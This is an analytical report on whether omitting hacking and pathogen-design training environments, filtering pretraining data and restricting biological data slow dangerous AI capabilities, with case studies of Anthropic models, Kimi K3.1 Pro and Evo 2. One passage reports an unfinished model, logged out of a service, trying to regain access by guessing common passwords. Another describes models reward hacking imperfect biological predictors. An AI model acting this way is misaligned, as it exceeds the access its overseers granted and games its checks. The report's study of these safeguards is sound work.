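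If Anthropic still left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5.5, then general training caught up with the company's best hacking model within months, and leaving the tasks out delayed the capability very little. If Anthropic put them back in, the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may partly show how quickly a capable model learns from such tasks, which would fit the argument that better general skills make a later hacking environment more effective. People outside the company don't know which happened, so they can't use Opus 5.5 as evidence for either conclusion.

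Anthropic now has to rely more on controlling access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on the models anyone can use, with three levels of wider access for vetted security professionals. Many blocked requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 instead, as 三村 notes, and the same happens with Fable 5.1 on most interfaces. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A model trained without cyber tasks can thus serve a purpose largely separate from slowing the frontier. As long as the safeguards work, its limited hacking skill determines how much hacking ability ordinary users can get.

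### What else could explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5?

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their possible exposure to hacking tasks. Mythos 5 costs twice as much to use, which suggests it is a larger model, although Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts and more likely to invent them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Opus 5 has the same weakness compared with Mythos 5. This could affect exploit development, which requires a lot of detailed technical knowledge.

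The models also differ in how well they handle long tasks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the model's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Exploit development is long and complex, so Mythos 5 might have led there even if no Claude model had been trained on hacking exercises. AISI's simulations are some evidence against this explanation, because they also take many steps and Opus 5 kept up.

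Comparing Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet line, helps show how much general ability can affect cyber scores. In the July results, Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of CyScenarioBench, while Opus 5 produced 99 and solved 33.7%. Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, so its lead must come from other differences between the models. That lead of 99 exploits and 30 percentage points is much larger than the gap of 33 exploits and 13 points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

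The best argument on the other side comes from programming and general work, where Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some. If Opus 5 nearly equals Mythos 5 at most things but clearly trails it at exploits, it may lack something specific to exploits. This is suggestive, but benchmarks can miss a larger model's advantages. In biology, the two models also scored about the same on Anthropic's automated tests, but the company judged Mythos 5 stronger based on other evidence.

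#### What Mythos 5 had practised

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 measures the effect of leaving out cyber training only if Mythos 5 had the training that Opus 5 lacked. This is uncertain because accounts conflict on how Mythos Preview learned to hack. If Anthropic's security team is right that Mythos Preview had no explicit training in hacking, and the same is true of Mythos 5, then neither model in the comparison had this training, and leaving it out can't explain any of the gap.

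This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's presentation of Opus 5's weaker exploit skills as deliberate. If general improvement was enough to make Mythos Preview an exceptional hacker, leaving out hacking tasks is a poor explanation for why Opus 5 fell short. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic trained Mythos 5 differently from Mythos Preview, or if Mythos Preview's general training included tasks that the company later classed as cyber and removed, but neither possibility is established.

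If Mythos 5 did practise on hacking tasks, the gap reflects both that practice and greater general ability. Abstention would then have lowered results by at most roughly 36 percentage points on Firefox and 33 complete exploits on ExploitBench. The true effect would probably be smaller, assuming that Mythos 5 is at least as capable overall.

#### What counts as a cyber task

Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on "cybersecurity tasks", while SecurityWeek says the company avoided direct training on offensive ones. If SecurityWeek's narrower description is accurate, Opus 5 could still have been trained on defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in source code. A model trained that way would be good at finding flaws and weaker at developing exploits, as Opus 5 is. Targeted training would then partly explain why Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws,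 and the evidence for transfer would be weaker.

Even the broader version covers only deliberate training, and ordinary programming practice already teaches some of what an intruder needs. Agents also learn to get around obstacles, some of which are security controls. During internal use, an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. It isn't clear from the incident where the model learned to do this, but it shows how easily ordinary work can turn into a crude form of intrusion.

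Opus 5's training data also included text generated by other models, which Anthropic doesn't name in its account of the data. If one of them was strong at hacking, Opus 5 could have gained some of that skill through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. There is no public evidence that this happened. Ruling it out would require a record of which models wrote the data and what tasks they had been trained on.

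### What a controlled comparison would need

A fair test would start with identical copies of one pretrained model and vary only what each copy practises afterwards. Two copies would not be enough, because the copy with hacking tasks would also get more training overall. A better design has three:

| Copy | General training | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| A | The same for all | None |
| B | The same for all | Hacking environments |
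| C | The same for all | Equally demanding programming environments without security tasks |

B and C should have equal numbers of attempts and equal computing power. The difference between their hacking scores would estimate what the hacking environments add beyond ordinary programming practice. The difference between C and A would show how much more programming practice alone improves hacking. Since the models differ only in their training after pretraining, a developer would not have to pretrain three large models.

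The researchers would have to write down what counts as a security task before training begins, then search the general tasks and model-generated data for anything that meets that definition. Outside testers should measure discovery and exploit development separately, on private tests that no copy is close to mastering, and give every copy the same tools, time and judge. With 250 attempts, as on the Firefox test, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus six percentage points if the attempts are independent. Attempts on related crashes probably aren't fully independent, so the real margin is wider. Training also involves chance, so the researchers would need to repeat the training runs to tell whether a difference between copies is larger than the usual variation.

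One round would measure the effect at only one level of general skill. Repeating it with a weaker and a stronger starting model would test whether hacking environments matter less as general training improves. The experiment could also end by giving copy C the hacking environments and counting how many attempts it needs to catch up with B. That would measure how much delay abstention still provides after a developer changes its mind or somebody else obtains the model.

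The experiment requires the environments to exist, and copy B is the kind of model that abstention is meant to prevent. A developer that already trains a specialised security model could run the comparison at little additional risk. A developer that abstains completely could more safely use a smaller, older model, but the result might not carry over to a frontier model that learns far more from each hacking task.

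## How does leaving out environments compare with filtering data?

Leaving hacking environments out of training keeps a model from practising hacking and being rewarded for it, but the model can still learn about hacking from public web text, such as security manuals, reports of software flaws and accounts of past attacks. Keeping that knowledge from the model takes a separate measure, data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the training data.

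The two measures are hard to compare because most public filtering experiments concern biology, while the best evidence on leaving out environments concerns hacking. In October 2026, however, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied both to one model and published their combined effect.

### Facts and practice

Some dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in few places. Nobody can deduce the result of a particular virology experiment, so a model trained without the paper or anything based on it probably doesn't know the result. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group EleutherAI of its filtering study, argues that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is of little help in building one, even if it never refuses a request. Filtering therefore has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user who gets past a filtered model's refusals still gets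 little dangerous information.

Other skills depend more on habits, such as running a program instead of guessing its output, or noticing that an approach has failed. A lack of such habits held back both the small model in the cipher study and OpenAI's gpt-oss. No particular set of documents contains these habits, so a filter has little to remove. Reinforcement learning improves them, and harmless tasks are enough for much of that training.

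Most hazardous skills need both knowledge and practice. Exploit development takes detailed technical knowledge and long trial and error. Work with pathogens depends heavily on published facts, but also on laboratory judgement that a model can't easily get from text or software.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the EleutherAI study, reports that filtering worked well against biological knowledge. It also notes that other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, hacking skill that grows out of ordinary programming should be hard to filter out,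 because the material that teaches it is spread across millions of harmless programs.

Either measure can fail because the model learns the skill in the way the other measure is meant to prevent. A model trained on filtered data may still find a technique by trial and error in a hacking environment, or look it up with a search tool, and the verifier will reward it for succeeding. A model that never trains in such an environment can still imitate written solutions to security exercises. The mathematics experiment by Cai and colleagues showed that a few worked solutions can greatly help a model with problems it couldn't solve before.

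Filtering may also make an existing environment less useful. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts if it has read about a type of flaw and in 1% if it hasn't. If it trains on groups of 16 attempts and needs at least one success in a group to learn from it, filtering out that reading lowers the share of useful groups from 56% to 15%. Training would start at about a quarter of the speed, though it could speed up as successes accumulate. By this reasoning, filtering data and leaving out environments should work better together than their separate effects suggest, at least for skills where a model needs some knowledge to get started.

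### How well filtering works against biological knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their data and safeguards. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them richer in instructions and specialised material. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, facts related to biological threats that are fairly harmless in themselves.

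The filter had up to two stages. First, a keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list. More than 90% of documents passed this stage, which took almost no computing. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

Keyword searches are a crude filter. In the final phase of training, the keyword search alone removed 9.36% of documents. Having a classifier review the flagged documents cleared nearly half of them, reducing the share removed to 4.96%. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much, and they used only keywords to filter the data for their most strictly filtered model.

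The result was hard to measure because the standard test, a multiple-choice exam called WMDP-Bio, is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but the drop was smaller than for models given a safeguard after pretraining that disrupts the processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no visible loss on tests unrelated to biology.

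Further training can give a model a skill that its developer removed or never taught, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested how much of it their filtered models could resist. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers concede that this is not very much in absolute terms. They expect good hazardous text to be the scarcer resource, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, even though the material is fairly harmless.

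A simpler weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed well, as the unfiltered model did. A model with a search tool can therefore fill many of the gaps that a filter leaves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when dangerous information is that easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds less. That is a fair reply when the person needs a single fact, but it is less convincing when a capable agent can find, compare and combine hundreds of sources.

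OpenAI's gpt-oss may be an example. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the model card, OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the worst-case study described earlier, much of the model's gain on biology questions came from web browsing. Browsing also helps unfiltered models with obscure facts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

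#### Anthropic's experiment

A week after that study appeared, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and replaced the removed examples with others from a larger pool so that both models had the same number.

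The filter lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the researchers count only the part above that:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The 2.9-point drop amounts to a reduction of a third because the unfiltered model knew so little to begin with. Each score has a margin of about 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real, but the experiment can't show how the same filter would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly. Scores on prose, programming, general knowledge and harmless natural science didn't fall significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some filter settings and losses at others.

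A classifier's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well it filters training data, and the reliable test is to train a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The filtering failed, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real web pages.

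Chen and colleagues didn't test whether later training would bring the knowledge back, and they name this as work still to do.

#### Finer filters and removable modules

Both experiments removed whole documents, so a long harmless article could be removed because of one paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. This gave a better trade-off than document filtering between suppressing unwanted skills and preserving the others. Token filtering also worked with imperfect labels, held up against later training on harmful material, and was more effective on larger models.

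The trend with size is encouraging, but it may not continue. The same paper warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful supplied in a prompt, and it calls for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, 400 times as many. The paper also describes a limit that better classifiers won't remove. An ideal filter would take out exactly the text that makes a model more capable of harm, whereas the classifier recognises text related to the subject. Much of the text that improves a skill like programming has nothing to do with security.

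Anthropic has since tried a method called GRAM, which puts the dual-use knowledge in a module that the developer can switch off. In tests at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with the module off matched one trained on filtered data, and the difference between having the module on and off widened as models grew. With this method, developers might not have to choose between a model that knows the material and one that doesn't, but the largest model tested was very small by current standards.

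### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with both measures

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and said it would publish the model's parameters by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. As the company increased this training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to some security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments.

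Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But the environments rewarded it for security work, so the skill did not come only from transfer. A developer that collects tasks for hundreds of domains can evidently include hacking practice without intending to.

Moonshot then removed the security material from both places and kept the ordinary programming tasks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports. To measure the effect, the company compared the released model with a similar version trained with that material left in. The test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to produce a working attack in an isolated environment. A score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that the model could break into eight out of ten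 programs in the world, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a report on a Russian security site.

| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored 90.5, which is 57.2 points above its predecessor's 33.3. With the removal, it scored 81.0, which is 9.5 points lower. The removal therefore prevented about one sixth of the gain and left the other 47.7 points. The predecessor could already do some harm, since NIST, the US standards agency, had seen it complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

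One sixth probably understates the effect somewhat, because a model with three tries can fail twice and still get full credit for a task. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, which is unrealistic, a score s would correspond to a success rate of 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3) per attempt. This gives about 13% for the predecessor, 54% for the version without the removal and 43% for the released model. On that scale, the measures removed 28% of the gain. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model is far better at this work than Kimi K3.

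The remaining skill has several possible sources. Moonshot says that programming, debugging and long tasks improve hacking automatically, which fits what happened with Anthropic's Opus 5. The removal may also have missed some security material. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have inherited knowledge from Kimi K3, the model Moonshot built it on, because cleaning the later data would not have erased what Kimi K3 had already learned. In the two 2025 experiments, the researchers trained their models from scratch, so those models had never seen the filtered text.

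#### Why nobody can divide the 9.5 points

It would be very useful to know how much of the reduction came from the missing environments. The published scores can't provide this, because there are two measures and therefore four possible versions of the model, of which Moonshot compared two:

| | Security environments kept | Security environments removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Security text kept** | 90.5% | No score |
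| **Security text removed** | No score | 81.0% |

The drop from removing both the text and the environments is 9.5 = T + E + I, where T is the drop from removing only the text, E is the drop from removing only the environments, and I is the amount that removing both adds to or subtracts from their sum. Very different values of T, E and I fit this equation because it has three unknowns.

If text and practice can replace each other, a model that loses one will learn the skill from the other. T and E might then both be close to zero, and nearly all of the 9.5 points would come from removing both at once. If practice instead helps only a model that has read enough to start succeeding, removing either one might be sufficient. T and E would then each be near 9.5, and I would be about −9.5, because adding the second measure would have no further effect. All 9.5 points might also have come from one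 measure alone.

A developer with Moonshot's data could fill the two empty cells by training two more versions, ideally several times each to allow for chance. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't reconstruct the other versions from its parameters. Until someone trains those versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence about the combined measures and shouldn't be used to measure the effect of leaving out environments alone.

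#### Whether the reduction was enough

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing parameters that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking skill. Maier reports the company's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's competing open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test. The removal thus moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above that competitor to below it.

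A small reduction can be enough to meet that aim. But the standard depends on what other developers have released, so it permits greater absolute skill each time one of them releases a more capable model. An organisation with poorly maintained software is little safer because the model attacking it is only the second-best available.

The reduction doesn't seem to have weakened the model's ordinary programming much. Moonshot reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that the released model programs well, but only running the same test on a version without the reduction would show whether it lost any programming ability.

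### Cost, precision and reversal

Filtering takes little computing power, but the developer has to do it before pretraining, and fixing a poor filter usually means pretraining again. Proving that a filter works also requires training at least two models from scratch, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the expense makes such work rare in public research. Not building an environment costs nothing, and testing the effect requires repeating only the later stages of training. The developer still has to sort the environments it does have, which could be a lot of work, given Moonshot's hundreds of domains. With both measures, people who wanted the skill for legitimate work probably lose more than the developer does.

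It is easier to specify exactly what to leave out with environments than with data. An environment has a stated objective and a verifier, so a reviewer can usually tell what it rewards, whereas a filter has to classify hundreds of millions of documents by their wording. But the effect of leaving out an environment is hard to predict. Omitting a hacking environment, for example, removes only the skills the model wouldn't have learned from ordinary programming, and developers can't easily tell in advance which those are. Filtering has a more predictable effect when the hazard is a set of rare facts.

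Neither measure necessarily covers saved transcripts of successful attacks. A developer that builds no environments for attack skills can still teach a model much of the skill by training it on transcripts bought from others. A filter that looks only for dangerous facts may miss these transcripts, so a careful policy would have to cover them explicitly.

Leaving out environments is easier for a developer to reverse than filtering data. A company that changes its mind can add hacking environments to its next round of post-training, and by then its model will have better general skills to use in them. To reverse a filter, the developer needs the text it removed and has to train the model further on it. Filtering is therefore a firmer commitment, but its mistakes are also harder to correct, for example if the filter removed harmless biology that medical researchers need.

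How much these measures matter depends on who will control the model. Once an open-weight model is public, the developer can't monitor its use, block requests or recall copies, so anything the developer wants to keep out has to be missing from the parameters at release. For biological facts, filtering currently has the better evidence, because *Deep Ignorance* tested how long the effect lasts. For hacking, the only published figure covers filtering and leaving out environments together, and the resulting model still solves four out of five difficult exploit tasks.

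A company that hosts its model can close part of the gap that filtering leaves by refusing requests, watching for misuse and deciding which search tools the model may use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a model without the dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Practice is harder to supply this way. A model can read about a particular flaw in a reference article, but reading can't quickly give it the reliability that comes from thousands of rewarded attempts. To offer vetted defenders that reliability, a company would probably need to train a second model, or a removable module like the one Anthropic tested for knowledge.

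## Could withholding checkers slow AI pathogen design?

Unlike hacking, pathogen design must ultimately be tested in a laboratory, which limits how many attempts a model could learn from. Researchers at the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used a DNA model called Evo 2 to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. A laboratory testing 285 designs a week would need about 28 weeks to match the 8,000 attempts in the small cipher experiment. Those viruses also had only 11 genes. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is still expensive and slow.

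A training environment for biological design therefore needs a substitute for the experiment, usually a predictor, which is a model trained on past laboratory measurements to estimate how a new design will behave. A predictor is fast enough to serve as a verifier, but its score is only an estimate.

### When the verifier is a prediction

Suppose one design in 1,000 works, and a predictor recognises 90% of the working designs but also approves 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 designs it will approve about 51, and on average fewer than one will work. The predictor is useful for deciding what to test, because the share of working designs rises from 0.1% overall to 1.8% among those it approves, but it makes a poor training reward, because about 98% of the rewarded designs are failures.

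Training can make the problem worse because it also reinforces the predictor's mistakes, and the model may drift towards designs unlike any in the predictor's data. This is a form of reward hacking, and it may go unnoticed until the designs reach a laboratory.

Good predictors can still guide design well. Arc's researchers used predictors to steer Evo 2 towards DNA that a mouse cell would keep open or closed in a chosen pattern, and the laboratory measurements closely matched the predictions. In a related but harder task, only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference between two types of human cell. Arc expects the method to work for other kinds of design "so long as a capable predictive model exists".

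That condition gives people three opportunities to withhold something, because a hazardous environment would need laboratory measurements of a dangerous trait, a predictor built from them, and a developer willing to train a model on the predictor's scores. Laboratories and their funders control new measurements. Whoever builds the predictor can restrict its use. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit security organisation NTI, proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools. An AI company decides whether to train its own models on the scores, and only declining at this last step is abstention in the strict sense.

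Restricting measurements limits the most people, because unpublished measurements are out of reach for every developer that can't make or obtain them. A company that declines to use a predictor as a reward limits only itself. Publication is also hard to undo. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

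Arc and the chip company NVIDIA built Evo 2 with researchers from three Californian universities. They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. For safety reasons, they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

Arc reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the output was "effectively random". The model remained useful for other medical work. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy in telling harmful from harmless mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer.

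The main objection is that other people can put the data back. Arc published the model's parameters and training code, and the excluded genomes are available elsewhere. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken the exclusion in a weekend for about $760. The evidence of improvement on viruses outside the new training data was statistically weak, and the researchers don't believe the result raises current risk. But specialists had already partly reversed the exclusion's effect. Undoing the exclusion takes an adversary some time and effort, and coding agents are reducing both.

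As with filtered text, the protection depends on how hard the missing material is to obtain. For Evo 2, most of that material was already public.

### Graded access to new data

Restricting data before publication would avoid that weakness. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and 10 colleagues (2026) propose that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Their proposal is more specific than an earlier call to control access to data and keep AI from aiding bioweapons development. More than 100 researchers endorsed that call after a conference marking 50 years since geneticists met at Asilomar to discuss the safety of their field.

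In a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort data into five "biosecurity data levels" by how much they expect the data to add to a model's dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
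| 2 | Hazardous traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Hazardous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses, with a secure research environment |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural viruses | Users screened in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and receive only results that have passed a check. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also keep the parameters of any model trained there, so the proposal would restrict some predictors as well as the measurements behind them. An independent board would write the rules, which would cover only newly created data, including data from privately funded laboratories.

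The evidence that withholding checkers would work is indirect. Evo 2 did worse on human viruses without the relevant data and improved when researchers added some back. ESM3, a protein model whose developers excluded viral proteins from its training data, also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. But these experiments mostly concern genetic and protein sequences, which the proposal places at level 1. Much of that data is already public, and a rule for new data can't withdraw it.

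The higher levels depend more on the assumption that models can't acquire the most dangerous capabilities without measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. They say they would have to revise the levels if models generalised well enough from sequence data, and they call for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets.

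Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author who otherwise praises the proposal, raises this problem for the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exemption helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but less in the first weeks, when they may not know what they are dealing with. It also wouldn't automatically open data on related viruses, which vaccine designers might have wanted to study years earlier.

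### How harmless tasks can teach design

A developer can avoid every hazardous predictor and still produce a model that is good at biological design. Anthropic tests its models on two harmless tasks made with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and these show how much of the skill is general.

One task concerns RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score for an undisclosed property. It has two hours of computing time to predict the scores of other sequences and to design the highest-scoring new ones it can. Dyno has given the same task to 57 human specialists since 2018. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of these specialists at prediction and above the 75th at design. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted the scores better than the best human.

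These results may understate the model's skill. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the human participants' resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's. The model might have done better with a larger computing budget.

The other task uses a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. The model estimates how likely the virus's protein shell is to assemble correctly in each of 1,000 unpublished variants. It sees no solved examples from this set and can submit its answers only once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company did not explicitly train its models for this task, yet Mythos-class models beat specialist protein models by reasoning alone. That is strong evidence of transfer, although shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting.

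Both tasks are tests, but a developer could have good medical reasons to train a model on many similar tasks. The model would learn to find patterns in a small dataset, build a predictor from them and choose promising designs. Anthropic treats this kind of design as an early step towards many different threats. However, harmless tasks don't supply the measurements that a predictor for a particular dangerous trait would need.

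Other developers use similar tasks. For example, OpenAI tests its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind 5.5 on protein and DNA design. Some of the skill also carries over to the laboratory. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models designed small proteins to attach to other proteins and succeeded on 14 of 15 targets.

Long projects remain harder. Anthropic gave two models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project that would deliver 30 designs for a protein that attaches to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two tries and none in the other. It kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, but they fit Anthropic's broader finding that Opus 5 is best at well-defined tasks with checkable results.

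Anthropic's overall judgement is similar. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the few experts capable of developing novel biological weapons, because the model has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic describes the research as "difficult-to-verify". The outside assessors agreed with the conclusion but noted that it depends heavily on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts. If the conclusion is right, the hardest parts of the work are also the hardest to build a verifier for.

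### Coding agents and automated laboratories

Coding agents make specialist biological models easier to use, so novices can run them and experts can try many more designs. Agents can also alter these models, as the Evo 2 case showed, or help people build new ones. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures. Mythos 5 has since trained its own genomics model in just over a week of largely autonomous work. Anthropic says the model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger.

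Data may be a more lasting obstacle than the cost of training. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble. Refusing to release a finished predictor will therefore achieve less over time if the data to rebuild it are public.

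The comparison shows what it would take to recreate the data, but the database is public, so nobody has to. The difficulty of collecting data is a barrier only if no one has collected the data yet or their owners keep them restricted. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they say they are uncertain. Some narrow capabilities may need little data, and agents could gather material now scattered across many publications.

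Automated laboratories could ease the bottleneck by producing new measurements. In the early examples that Righetti and colleagues describe, an AI system plans the experiments and people carry them out. If machines did the laboratory work too, a model could learn from real results instead of depending on a predictor for its reward. Practice would still be slower than in hacking, because every attempt would use materials and laboratory time.

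Physical experiments also involve suppliers and laboratory operators, who can refuse an order. Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory screening of DNA orders and oversight of laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. A coding agent can help someone retrain a model at home, but it can less easily help them get DNA that a company refuses to make.

### The cost to vaccines and treatments

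The data that could help a model design a dangerous virus can also help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, and even a narrow restriction would fall mainly on those researchers. Secure research environments are expensive, particularly when they need enough computing power to train AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to fund one that small laboratories can use. Reviewing requests for data could also delay research. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which already controls access to some human genetic data, can take months to consider a request. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

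Broader exclusions would have greater drawbacks. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems start from enormous volumes of general data, and that exclusions can remove large parts of it. US policy also favours using more data. A federal commission's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* describes biological data as especially important for AI, and the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

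Restricting a finished model can also hold back useful research. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and acknowledged that its safeguards were too broad. Anthropic's protein designers, who had unrestricted access to the underlying model, found that it sped up parts of their work about tenfold. In one of their studies, nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. The company planned to give some outside researchers similar access, but most would have to wait.

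Abstention in the strict sense should hinder medicine less than any of these measures. If an AI company declines to train its general models on a predictor for a dangerous trait, vaccine researchers can still use the predictor and the measurements behind it. They lose only the help of a general model that has practised on that trait. The loss grows if the company also avoids harmless design tasks, as a cautious company will be tempted to do given the evidence of transfer. That would give up a great deal of useful work to remove skills that general training partly supplies anyway.

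### Whether scarce data change the answer

Declining to build environments is probably more workable for pathogen design than for hacking because the data are scarce. A simple program can generate thousands of cipher puzzles, but an environment for a dangerous biological trait needs measurements that only a well-equipped laboratory can make. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' work, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Most of the data in the proposal's higher levels come from the United States, according to the notes for *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast with two of the proposal's authors. Relatively few institutions would therefore have to cooperate at first, although other countries would also need to follow the rules.

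This advantage applies to the design of new pathogens. A model can help someone with a known pathogen by supplying published facts and troubleshooting laboratory work, and it does not need practice on a design predictor to do either.

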